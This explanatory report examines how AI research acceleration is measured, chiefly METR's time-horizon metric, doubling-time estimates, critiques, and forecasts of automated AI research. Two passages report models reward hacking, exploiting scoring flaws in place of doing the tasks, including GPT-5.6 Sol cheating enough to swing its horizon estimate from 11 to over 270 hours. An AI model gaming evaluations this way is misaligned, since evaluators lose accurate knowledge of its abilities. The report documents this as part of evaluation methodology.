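Even a company with full access to its own data can notice an acceleration too late. On 26 October 2026, Anthropic warned prospective investors that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. According to Zinner, Anthropic added in a revised filing a week later that this had already occurred.

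Evidence that is available earlier is often less reliable. METR reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which relied partly on a staff survey. It found the survey weak evidence about risk because of its small sample, coarse answer options and the way it framed its questions. Earlier METR research had also shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such surveys. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR recommended a larger, better-designed survey and more evidence that could give early warning.

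The most informative data are inside AI companies because the research happens there. Only the companies know how they divide their compute, which tasks they give to AI and how often people have to correct it. Toner and colleagues point out that company researchers also often use new models before the public can. Outside tests that start at a model's release may miss months of its use in research.

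Companies have reason to keep this information private because it could help competitors. What they publish may be biased in either direction. Toner and colleagues note that a company might choose results that attract investors. Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest that a company might understate automation for fear of government intervention. They propose confidential reports to governments, perhaps published only as industry-wide totals. Some participants in the CSET workshop warned that strict legal requirements could make companies more guarded about what they now share informally.

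Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Dario Amodei has called for independent evaluators inside AI companies, with access similar to an employee's. That access would help the evaluators judge the evidence, but it wouldn't necessarily help anyone else. For example, METR's work at Anthropic drew on forecasts of future models' scores, but Zinner reports that Anthropic's redactions prevented METR from sharing them.

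## How agents' task length is measured, and how fast it has grown

The time horizon, which measures AI systems by how long the tasks they can complete take humans, has a longer public record than the other indicators. METR introduced it with *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) because people can learn little from a high benchmark score about what an AI system can do in the real world. People already understand human working time, and they can use it to compare very different models. OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019, could complete only tasks that take programmers about two seconds, according to the newsletter Understanding AI, while GPT-5 could complete tasks of around three hours in 2025.

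### From human times to a horizon

METR's tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each is self-contained and has a clear test of success that a computer can apply. One task, which takes human programmers about eight hours, is to rewrite trade-execution software to use custom code for Nvidia chips while keeping all its functions.

METR measures how long a task takes people by paying skilled professionals, with about five years of relevant experience on average, to do it as quickly as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. METR then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, which gives one very slow person less influence than an ordinary average would. If three people succeed in 40, 60 and 90 minutes, the geometric mean is the cube root of 40 × 60 × 90, or 60 minutes. Where METR has no reliable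 human times, it uses experts' estimates or times from its own quality checks.

Next, METR adjusts the agent's setup using a few practice tasks, then runs the agent six times on each test task. Reviewers check suspicious runs for *reward hacks*, in which the agent exploits a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. The whole process takes one to two weeks or more, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

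Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that stays between 0 and 100 per cent, to the agent's results. As *METR Time Horizons* explains, the curve predicts success from the logarithm of human time. One way to write it is

probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ H)^k)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, and k sets how steeply the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals H, the probability is one half, so H is the 50 per cent time horizon.

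Suppose an agent makes 60 attempts at tasks of each of six lengths, with these invented results:

| Human time | Successes out of 60 | Observed success rate | Fitted curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 49 | 82% | 80% |
| 30 minutes | 39 | 65% | 67% |
| 1 hour | 31 | 52% | 50% |
| 2 hours | 19 | 32% | 33% |
| 4 hours | 12 | 20% | 20% |
| 8 hours | 7 | 12% | 11% |

The curve that best fits these results has H very close to one hour and k very close to 1. The agent's 50 per cent horizon is therefore about one hour, and its 80 per cent horizon is about 15 minutes. It still completes some eight-hour tasks and fails some 15-minute ones.

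### What a 16-hour horizon does not mean

The hours in a 16-hour horizon measure a person's working time, not the agent's running time. When agents succeed, they are typically several times faster than people, partly because they take fewer steps and look up less.

The agent's 50% success rate on 16-hour tasks is also an average, and its rate on any one task may be much higher or lower. METR looked at GPT-5's results on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, which was close to its horizon at the time. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of these tasks, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If an agent fails at a task, asking it again might therefore not help.

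The human times come from people who are new to the task, such as freelancers or recent hires. An employee who already knows the code might finish much sooner. Naam mentions estimates that an expert could be up to ten times faster. A 16-hour task on METR's scale might then take such an expert less than two hours.

Length also depends on whether the parts of a task can be done separately. Solving 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems would take a person 1,000 hours, but METR counts it as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, since many people or agents could share the work. A long task in METR's sense is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair reveals a problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

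Most jobs also include work that METR's tasks leave out, such as dealing with other people and pursuing goals that a computer can't score. Agents did worse on the messier tasks in METR's original paper, and Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that no model at the time succeeded on more than 30 per cent of the messier half. Even within AI research, the task length agents reach on a benchmark can be far from what they manage at work. OpenAI estimates in *Research acceleration* (2026) that its agents completed 46 per cent of the company's own two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided in October 2026.

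### The series from GPT-4 onwards

In January, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models after expanding its task set from 170 to 228 tasks. The table shows the results for six of them.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 h 46 min |
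| o3 | April 2025 | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 1 h 41 min | 58 minutes to 2 h 50 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |

The intervals are too wide to rank o3 against Claude Opus 4, or even to be sure that Claude Opus 4.5 beat GPT-5. But measured task length has risen about 90-fold since GPT-4, far more than this uncertainty could explain.

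All of these figures predate METR's March 2026 correction of a mistake in its *regularisation*, a technique that keeps a fitted curve from taking extreme shapes. The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20 per cent, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). A 20 per cent cut would lower Claude Opus 4.5's horizon to about 4 hours 16 minutes. This would remove only about a third of one doubling, so it affects the level of the horizon much more than the long-term trend.

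Later models had longer horizons. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) gives a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. On 8 May, METR added a result for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's newest model at the time. Its horizon was "at least 16 hours", The Decoder reported in *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* (2026). The same day, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

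METR's chart doesn't include all of the best models because its staff have limited time. Its page listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without a time horizon. A gap between two points can therefore reflect METR's workload as well as the pace of progress.

### How fast the horizon doubles

METR's January estimates of the doubling time depend heavily on the starting date. In this table, "old tasks" means the original 170 tasks. The last column shows how much the horizon would grow in a year at the newer estimate.

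| Period | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

These estimates also all predate the March correction. METR didn't retest GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 on the new tasks, so the trend since 2019 combines old results for those models with newer results for later ones.

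The doubling time is shorter when measured from a later starting date, which suggests that growth sped up. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt saw the same pattern before METR changed its tasks. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he put the doubling time at around 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025, and judged that progress was perhaps 50 per cent faster than it had been. He had also thought there were reasonable arguments for a much bigger jump, to a horizon of about eight hours by August 2025, but this did not happen.

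The 89-day figure is the weakest of METR's estimates because it uses the shortest period and the fewest models, and METR gave no confidence interval for it. Later estimates show slower growth. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found a doubling time of 4.2 months for METR's 80 per cent horizon. Anthropic's figure was roughly four months, close to METR's own estimate for the period since 2023.

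The choice of tasks also affects the measured growth rate. When METR changed its task set, its task-length estimates fell by 35 and 57 per cent for two versions of GPT-4, but rose by 55 per cent for GPT-5 and 11 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5. Lower estimates for old models and higher ones for new models shortened the doubling time since 2023 by about a fifth. METR considers the new set better overall but says its tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty.

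A tenfold increase in task length doesn't always mean the same increase in difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. He found that difficulty barely changes between about 2 and 30 minutes, then rises steadily again. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

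This may explain part of the apparent acceleration. METR put GPT-4o, released in May 2024, at about five minutes on the new tasks, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released nine months later, at an hour. Most of that rise was in a range where extra minutes add little difficulty. But the horizon kept growing fast afterwards, doubling about every 113 days from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5, or every 130 days if Claude Opus 4.5's figure was 20 per cent too high. These are rough calculations from two points, but both are faster than the seven-month doubling time for the whole period since 2019.

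METR also found that an exponential curve fitted the data for models released between early 2019 and March 2025 much better than a straight line or a *hyperbolic* curve, which rises towards infinity at a finite date. It found no sign of a slowdown that would justify an S-shaped curve. The comparison ends before most of the models in the table above were released, so it can't show whether the doubling time has kept shrinking since.

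### The 80 per cent horizon

METR also reports the task length at which an agent succeeds 80 per cent of the time, because few people would give an important job to an assistant that fails half the time. In the formula, this length is H ÷ 4^(1/k). METR calculates both horizons from the same runs and the same curve.

The 80 per cent horizon is much shorter than the 50 per cent horizon. METR's original figures for GPT-5, quoted by tdo (2025) in the LessWrong thread *tdko's Shortform*, were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50 per cent and 25 minutes at 80 per cent, so the 50 per cent horizon was about five and a half times as long. For Claude Mythos Preview, Naam gives about four hours at 80 per cent, at most a quarter of its 50 per cent horizon.

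METR finds that the 50 per cent and 80 per cent horizons grow at very similar rates. If both double every four months and the 50 per cent horizon is five and a half times the 80 per cent horizon, a model's 80 per cent horizon matches the 50 per cent horizon of models from about ten months earlier.

One commenter in the LessWrong thread took GPT-5's 80 per cent horizon of 25 minutes as strong evidence against *AI 2027*, a forecast by the AI Futures Project. The forecast's superexponential curve had that horizon reaching four hours at the end of 2025, and the commenter couldn't see how any model would get there in time. None did, but on Naam's figure Claude Mythos Preview reached four hours in early 2026. Part of the rise since GPT-5 came from METR changing its tasks rather than from better models. Still, people who dismissed the forecast because of one low measurement were too confident.

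METR does not report a 99 per cent horizon. Extending the curve through GPT-5's two original figures would give about half a minute, but that estimate is unreliable. To measure the horizon properly, METR would need many more tasks, most of them very short. A few broken tasks could also distort the result. If one task in a hundred had a faulty scoring program, even a perfect agent would only just reach 99 per cent.

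### Errors in the human times

A time horizon is only as accurate as the human completion times used to calculate it, and few of these have been measured for long tasks. In January 2026, 31 of METR's 228 tasks took people an estimated eight hours or more, but METR had measured human times for only five of them. The time horizons of the best models therefore depend mostly on judgements of how long tasks would take people.

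ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, examined how sensitive METR's estimates are to the human times. METR's method treats each human time as exactly known and ignores failed human attempts. Allowing for uncertainty in the times widened the confidence intervals by 14 per cent. Including failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent, since a person who gives up on a task would have needed longer than those who finished. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

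The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. This makes sense because if every task takes twice as long as METR estimates, every model's horizon doubles, and the line on a logarithmic chart moves up without getting steeper. The analysis deserves some caution because it is a forum post and AI wrote nearly all of its code, but the code is public.

An error that affects long tasks more than short ones would change the slope. For example, if METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest professionals, the recorded times for those tasks would be shorter than a typical professional would need, and horizons would have grown faster than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

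### Models that outgrow the test

Once an agent succeeds on most of the longest tasks, its horizon lies beyond the range of the data. The result then depends on the shape of the curve, and a small change in the agent's score can make an enormous difference. With k at 0.8, close to the value implied by GPT-5's original figures, a success rate on eight-hour tasks translates into these horizons:

| Success rate on 8-hour tasks | Implied 50% horizon |
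|---|---|
| 65% | 17 hours |
| 75% | 32 hours |
| 85% | 70 hours |
| 95% | 317 hours |

METR runs each task six times, so 31 long tasks give 186 attempts. The difference between 85 and 95 per cent of those attempts is about 19.

Cheating makes this problem worse. In a June 2026 report on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR estimated the model's horizon at 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the attempts in which the model cheated. Counting cheating as failure lowers the estimate, although the model might have been able to do some of those tasks honestly, and counting it as success raises the estimate by crediting the model with work it never did. METR did not consider these figures robust. The range covers more than four doublings, or about a year and a half of progress if the horizon doubles every four months.

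Without reliable measurements, forecasters have to extrapolate. Naam describes a chart in which Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, uses Anthropic's internal capabilities index to estimate that the best available models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. His estimate depends on the relationship between index scores and horizons seen on shorter tasks still holding for tasks nobody has tested properly.

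METR responded by making the test harder. Its November 2026 update, by Kinniment and colleagues, added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, says that some capabilities were still improving exponentially but that models were weaker at tasks requiring judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI, its staff found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

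The new tasks extend the scale, but they again raise the problem of measuring how long humans take. Timing several professionals on a month-long task would require months of skilled labour, and some of them would fail. METR therefore has to rely more on estimates as the tasks get longer.

### Horizons in other fields

METR's main chart mostly covers software tasks. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to nine benchmarks in areas including scientific reasoning, mathematics, robotics, computer use and self-driving. Many of these had less detailed results than METR's own tasks, and the data were often less reliable.

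Horizons in most of these areas grew at rates similar to the seven-month doubling that METR had found for software, but their lengths were very different. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude, so the same AI system might handle hours of work in one field and only minutes or seconds in another.

A field whose horizon is 100 times shorter than another's is 6.6 doublings behind. If both improve at the same rate, it trails by almost four years when horizons double every seven months, or a little over two years when they double every four. But the study dates from July 2025, so it can't show whether the other fields have kept up with software's faster growth since then.

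Cybersecurity is an exception with more recent data. The UK AI Security Institute tracks the length of hacking tasks that AI models can complete, and in 2026 the newest models were ahead of the trend since 2024. The Institute uses its own tasks, so this result supports METR's finding of fast recent growth. It is weaker evidence about other kinds of work, because hacking is similar to programming and a computer can often check whether an attack succeeded.

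## What longer tasks do and do not show

Many people treat growth in the length of tasks AI agents can complete, known as their time horizon, as a sign that an intelligence explosion is near. *Automating AI Research* (2026), in Jack Clark's newsletter *Import AI*, uses the time horizon as evidence that AI is taking over AI research. *The Coming Intelligence Explosion*, a blog essay, relies on the same trend. Wiblin now urges caution but admits he has drawn similar conclusions from METR's chart before.

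Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. The time horizon doubles in less and less time.
2. METR's tasks resemble AI research.
3. AI is therefore doing more and more of that research.
4. AI progress therefore feeds itself.

Someone can accept all of METR's measurements and still reject the argument at any of these points.

### Whether the doubling time is still shrinking

A constant doubling time, however short, gives only exponential growth, so the first premise holds only if the doubling time keeps shrinking.

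Import AI gives horizons of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 in 2022, 4 minutes for GPT-4 in 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in 2024 and 6 hours for GPT-5.2 in 2025. Each horizon is eight to ten times the previous one, but growth was not a steady exponential because the releases were unevenly spaced. o1 came out 21 months after GPT-4, so the horizon doubled about every six months between them. GPT-5.2 came out a year after o1, which gives a doubling time of less than four months.

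Growth sped up around 2024, but it is much less clear whether it has kept speeding up since. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a statistical analysis on LessWrong, fits four curves to METR's data up to GPT-5.2. One is a steady exponential, two accelerate and one levels off, and all four fit about equally well. The author also tried a curve that reaches infinity on a particular date, but the data gave almost no information about the date.

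A METR researcher replied that results going back to 2019 would rule out some of these shapes. The author added the older models and still found little difference in fit. However, with those models included, there is a visible kink around the time of o1 that a single smooth curve fits poorly, which is some evidence for a single step.

Training for reasoning could explain such a step. OpenAI's o1 was among the first models trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. Wiblin notes that the Epoch Capabilities Index began to rise two to three times as fast when these models arrived in September 2024. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) suggests that the underlying models had already stopped improving much, and that better reasoning kept overall capabilities rising for a while. It argues that a curve that levels off fits METR's data about as well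 as an exponential. METR's later results show no plateau up to May 2026, but an S-shaped curve can look exponential until shortly before it flattens.

More compute is another explanation for the longer time horizons. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models the horizon as depending on training compute and algorithms, which improve because companies invest in compute. The horizon's growth is then proportional to the growth of compute, so if compute grew half as fast, the horizon would take twice as long to double. The model fits the trend from 2019 to 2025 even though it rules out an explosion driven by software alone. But it assumes constant growth over that period, so it explains the long-run trend better than it explains the change in 2024.

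Help from AI is a poor explanation for that change because the help came too late. According to OpenAI, its typical researcher made only modest use of coding agents at the start of 2026. Until June of that year, agents across its research organisation ran for fewer hours in total than the staff worked. If AI's help has sped up progress since then, the doubling time should have shortened again.

### A bend too small to detect

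Suppose the best agent has a horizon of 16 hours, the most that METR could reliably measure in May 2026. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of coding agents, counts a skilled person's working month as 167 hours. The horizon would have to double about 3.4 times to reach that length (log₂(167 ÷ 16) ≈ 3.4).

At a steady 89 days per doubling, this takes about 301 days. If each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the last, it takes

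89 × (1 − 0.9^3.4) ÷ (1 − 0.9) ≈ 267 days

The table follows both cases over a longer period.

| Days from the start | Horizon with steady doubling | Horizon with shrinking doubling time | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 | 32 hours | 32 hours | None |
| 178 | 64 hours | 69 hours | 9% |
| 267 | 128 hours | 167 hours | 31% |
| 356 | 256 hours | 461 hours | 80% |
| 445 | 512 hours | 1,529 hours | 199% |

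In January, METR (2026) said its margin of error was roughly a factor of two in each direction, and larger for the newest models. A model with a true horizon of 128 hours could therefore have a measured horizon anywhere from 64 to 256 hours, a range that includes 167. The two cases take a little more than a year to differ by a factor of two, when the horizons are about 300 and 600 hours.

Testing several models along the way would average out some of the error, but not errors that affect all of them, such as a wrong estimate of how long the hardest tasks take people. *The Customer Is the Builder* also leaves out models with horizons above 16 hours when fitting its trend. This avoids unreliable data but excludes the models most likely to show a new acceleration.

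The choice of curve matters more in longer forecasts. In the LessWrong analysis, the steady exponential reaches a one-month horizon ten months after the fastest-accelerating curve does. For a 125-year horizon, the gap is 31 months.

### Shrinking doubling times without feedback

Even a clear and lasting acceleration in the horizon would not show that AI was improving AI. Skilled people can finish very long projects because they notice and fix their mistakes. An agent that matched people on tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon. To reach an infinite horizon, the agent's horizon would have to grow faster than any exponential at some point, even if its skills improved at a constant rate.

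Suppose an agent's horizon depends on how far it falls short of people at finding and fixing its own mistakes, and halving the shortfall doubles the horizon. The agent starts eight points short, with a 16-hour horizon, and gains one point every three months.

| Months from the start | Points short of people | Horizon | Time for the latest doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 16 hours | |
| 12 | 4 | 32 hours | 12 months |
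| 18 | 2 | 64 hours | 6 months |
| 21 | 1 | 128 hours | 3 months |
| 24 | 0 | No limit | |

Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, even though the agent's skill improves steadily and AI does not help with the research. The numbers are invented, and nobody knows how closely real agents follow this pattern.

Measuring progress by task length can also make AI ability seem to accelerate when it hasn't. Fithian found that tasks get hardly any harder for AI between about 2 and 30 minutes, and sees no reason to assume that the current relationship between length and difficulty will hold for tasks longer than those tested so far. If difficulty barely rose between 100 and 1,000 hours, time horizons would grow rapidly through that range even if ability improved no faster than before. If difficulty rose unusually steeply, a real acceleration in ability could look like ordinary progress.

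### How closely the tasks resemble AI research

According to Transformer, only seven of METR's 170 original tasks were complex AI research tasks. The rest were 97 general software tasks and 66 single-step tasks that take people 30 seconds or less.

The tasks were also much tidier than real research. METR rated its longer tasks for "messiness" on a 16-point scale. According to *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, they averaged 3.2, and none scored above 8. METR thought writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Researchers often have to work out what the problem is, ask colleagues for missing information and decide whether an ambiguous result is worth following up.

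People already divide messy research into clean pieces and give those to agents, which can save a great deal of time. But people still do the dividing, and that requires much of the judgement that METR's tasks leave out. OpenAI classified what its researchers' agents produced and found that high-level planning made up a minimal share.

Wiblin points out that coding is only one part of AI research, and staff spend less of their time on it as AI takes it over. Agents might therefore master software tasks years before they can do the rest. He cites AA-Briefcase, a test that includes sorting through thousands of disorganised files and balancing people's competing demands. The best model, Claude Fable 5, met every requirement in only about 3 per cent of the tasks, though this is a demanding standard because a single omission counts as failure. Wiblin thinks models are improving at messy work,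 but he knows of no test that can show whether their performance on it is catching up with their performance on clean tasks.

### Success half the time

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longstanding critic of claims about AI progress, objects that METR's headline figure requires agents to succeed only half the time. This threshold matters most when a project needs many steps in a row. If an agent has an 80 per cent chance of completing each of ten independent steps, it completes all ten only 11 per cent of the time. With a 50 per cent chance at each step, it does so about once in a thousand attempts.

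Lower reliability matters less when someone can easily check the result. A researcher can ask an agent for ten versions of a program, test them and keep the one that works. But this doesn't help if the agent always fails the task or if checking an answer takes as long as finding it.

Marcus's objection applies to how much agents can do now, not to how quickly they are improving, because the 50 and 80 per cent horizons have grown at similar rates. Agents that are too unreliable for a task today may be reliable enough after the horizons double several more times.

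The length of task that agents can complete 80 per cent of the time (their 80 per cent horizon) is also hard to estimate, partly because tasks of the same length vary greatly in difficulty. The LessWrong analysis estimates that the most recent model in one of its comparisons, probably Claude Opus 4.5, has an 80 per cent horizon of about 110 minutes for tasks of average difficulty but only five minutes for tasks picked at random. METR's own figure was 42 minutes. A statistician who works with METR used a similar method and got results about twice as high as METR's for recent models, partly because he treated estimated human completion times differently.

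### OpenAI's record of real research tasks

OpenAI has published a more direct test of whether agents can do AI research. The company used an AI system to examine its researchers' sessions with coding agents, estimate how long a person would have needed for each task, and judge whether the agent succeeded.

Naam reads the resulting chart as showing that agents succeeded without human intervention on 86 per cent of tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. He puts the 80 per cent horizon at roughly 15 minutes for the first seven months of 2026, with July similar. He estimates from the Epoch Capabilities Index that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol should have an 80 per cent horizon of about four hours on METR's tasks, or 16 times as long. *AI 2027* forecast about 11 hours for July 2026, or 44 times the 15-minute figure. Naam concludes that real AI research is at least an order of magnitude harder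 than benchmarks suggest.

OpenAI's account supports part of this. People had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months, it reports. But it doesn't give an 80 per cent horizon, so the 15-minute figure is Naam's reading of a chart. OpenAI also says that success rates generally rose between January and July across several task lengths, which is hard to reconcile with Naam's view that July was nothing special.

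Naam acknowledges that the two settings he compares are not directly comparable. In METR's tests, nobody can intervene, and the instructions contain everything the agent needs. An OpenAI researcher might intervene because the agent is stuck, but also to save time or add a detail missing from the request. Counting every intervention as a failure therefore makes agents look less capable than they are.

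Other features of the data could make agents look more capable than they are. Researchers choose which tasks to give agents and probably avoid tasks they expect the agents to fail. OpenAI also left out sessions with unclear outcomes, some of which may have been failures.

The two measures of task length may also differ. METR times people who are new to a task, and someone who already knows the code might be up to ten times faster. OpenAI doesn't say whose working time it estimated. If it assumed someone who knows the code, a 15-minute task could be up to two and a half hours long on METR's scale, and most of the 16-fold gap would disappear.

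People had to step in on so many of the longer tasks that Naam is probably right that benchmarks overstate what agents can do alone in a research company, but how much they overstate it is very uncertain.

### The horizon needed to automate coding

Forecasters who use the time horizon have to decide how long a horizon would be enough. The AI Futures Project chooses the horizon at which it expects an Automated Coder, an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human software engineers. The project's model converts this horizon into the effective compute needed, then estimates when companies will have that much compute.

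In April 2026, Kokotajlo and colleagues reported that Kokotajlo had lowered his best guess for the required 80 per cent horizon from three years of human work to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. The change was reasonable, since the agent seemed more useful than he had expected from its horizon. But it rested on his judgement of the agent's usefulness, and he could not have determined the right threshold from METR's data alone.

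Nine more doublings would take the horizon from four hours to a work-year, which is about 2,000 hours. Reaching the older threshold of three years would take about 1.6 further doublings, or just over six months at four months per doubling. The same update shortened Kokotajlo's estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, which brings the one-year threshold forward by more than a year.

Even if task length doubled every four months, it would take about three years to grow from four hours in early 2026 to one work-year in early 2029. Kokotajlo's median date for an Automated Coder was mid-2028, so his forecast seems to rely partly on the doubling time continuing to shrink, which the data can't yet confirm.

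By August, Lifland and colleagues regarded the uncertainty about the threshold and about the shape of the trend as "huge weaknesses". They added two other methods, one based on AI companies' revenue and one on coding uplift, the speed-up that AI gives software engineers. They prefer coding uplift because they are less uncertain about how much uplift would correspond to an Automated Coder, and because the result depends less on whether growth is superexponential.

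A simple version assumes that the extra work done thanks to AI (uplift minus one) grows exponentially. Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2, the doubling time of the extra work at five months, and the uplift needed at 20. The extra work must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

All three methods predicted similar dates, which Lifland and colleagues found somewhat encouraging. The agreement would be more convincing if the methods were independent, but better coding agents raise horizons, uplift and revenue together, and all three feed into the same model of effective compute.

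### From automated tasks to self-sustaining progress

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, uses horizon growth to estimate how quickly AI is taking over research. His model assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its horizon and none that are longer. It also assumes a particular pattern for how researchers' hours are spread across tasks of different lengths:

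share of work left to people ∝ horizon^(−1.31)

Under this rule, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 per cent of the remaining human work. Going from 16 hours to 167 would leave people with about 5 per cent of the work they had at 16 hours. Tadepalli considers exponents from 0.52 to 1.87 possible, which would leave them with from 30 per cent to 1 per cent. He estimates the exponent from 96 of METR's tasks, so the calculation depends on those tasks resembling AI research.

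In this model, progress feeds itself only if AI both takes on more tasks and becomes more efficient at the tasks it already does. With a fixed number of chips, even rapid automation isn't enough, because it spreads the same computing power over more tasks. Greater efficiency lets the same chips supply more research labour, but without further automation, progress is still limited by how fast people do the tasks that AI can't.

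Tadepalli calculates one return for capability, meaning the spread of AI to more tasks, and another for efficiency. Progress accelerates only if both returns are above 1. He counts only the 46 per cent of horizon growth that he attributes to better software, because extra training compute would not be available in an explosion with fixed chips. His central estimates are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency.

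Faster or slower horizon growth makes little difference, because the lower return determines the outcome. If horizons grew twice as fast, the return for capability would rise to about 6.9, but the return for efficiency would still be 1.07. If they grew half as fast, the return for capability would be about 1.7, still well above the threshold.

Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with different plausible inputs. Both returns were above 1 in 49 per cent of them, though he warns against treating this as the probability of an explosion. Knowing the exact growth rate of the time horizon would remove almost none of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs in the model, while knowing the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 per cent of it.

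The model leaves out the need for chips to run experiments, a need that could make an explosion harder. It also counts AI with better research judgement than any human only as a gain in efficiency, which could understate the chance of an explosion. Still, it shows how horizons could keep growing very fast without progress driving further progress. Published estimates of efficiency progress, which matters most in the model, differ by a factor of about ten.

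## How much AI speeds up AI research

A time horizon measures what an agent can do in a test, not how much faster it makes a company's research. Quoted figures for that speed-up range from below 1 times, meaning AI slows people down, to 52 times. Much of the range comes from confusing four quantities. The table gives an example of each, mostly from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*.

| Quantity | What it means | Example |
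|---|---|---|
| Share of the work | How much of some kind of work AI does | In May 2026, Claude wrote over 80% of the code that Anthropic merged |
| Speed on one task | How many times faster a particular job gets done | Claude traced a fault in about two hours that would normally take two to three days |
| Researcher's uplift | How many times more work a person gets done with AI than without it | The median estimate among 130 Anthropic research staff was about 4 |
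| Progress multiplier | How many times faster AI capabilities improve than they would without AI's help | In April 2026, Anthropic put its own "well short of" 2 |

A high figure in one row can go with a low figure in the next. AI could write all of a company's code and save no time if checking the code took people as long as writing it once did. It could do a job ten times faster, but a researcher who spends one hour a week on that job would save less than an hour. Researchers who get twice as much done may still have to wait for the same chips to run their experiments.

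Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. According to Import AI, Claude Opus 4 made the code 2.9 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Claude has clearly become much better at this kind of engineering, but the 52-fold figure depends heavily on how inefficient the original code was. It doesn't measure how fast Claude works, and Anthropic warns against reading it as a speed-up of real training runs.

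### The bottleneck

Suppose a researcher spends half of a 40-hour week coding, and AI makes coding eight times faster. The same code now takes 2.5 hours instead of 20. The other work still takes 20 hours, so the researcher finishes the week's work in 22.5 hours, and the whole job goes about 1.8 times as fast (40 ÷ 22.5). In general, if a share p of the work becomes s times faster and the rest doesn't change,

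speed-up of the whole job = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

| Share of the job that is coding | Coding 2 times faster | Coding 8 times faster | Coding instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 50% | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 75% | 1.6 | 2.9 | 4 |
| 90% | 1.8 | 4.7 | 10 |

This is Amdahl's law. In the example, coding now takes up only 11 per cent of the researcher's time, so doubling its speed again would raise the overall speed-up only from 1.78 to 1.88. Any large further gain has to come from speeding up the rest of the job. Anthropic has already run into this problem. As Claude wrote more code, people could not review it fast enough, and staff came up with far more ideas and tools than the company could pursue.

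The formula assumes that the researcher keeps doing the same mix of work. In practice, people do more of the tasks that now take less time, and the benefit is larger if the extra work is useful. Much of the dispute about Anthropic's code figures is over whether the extra code is useful.

### What the companies report

Anthropic's records attribute to Claude over 80 per cent of the lines of code that reach production, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The company's leaders have publicly estimated 90 per cent or more, but they also count scripts and experimental code.

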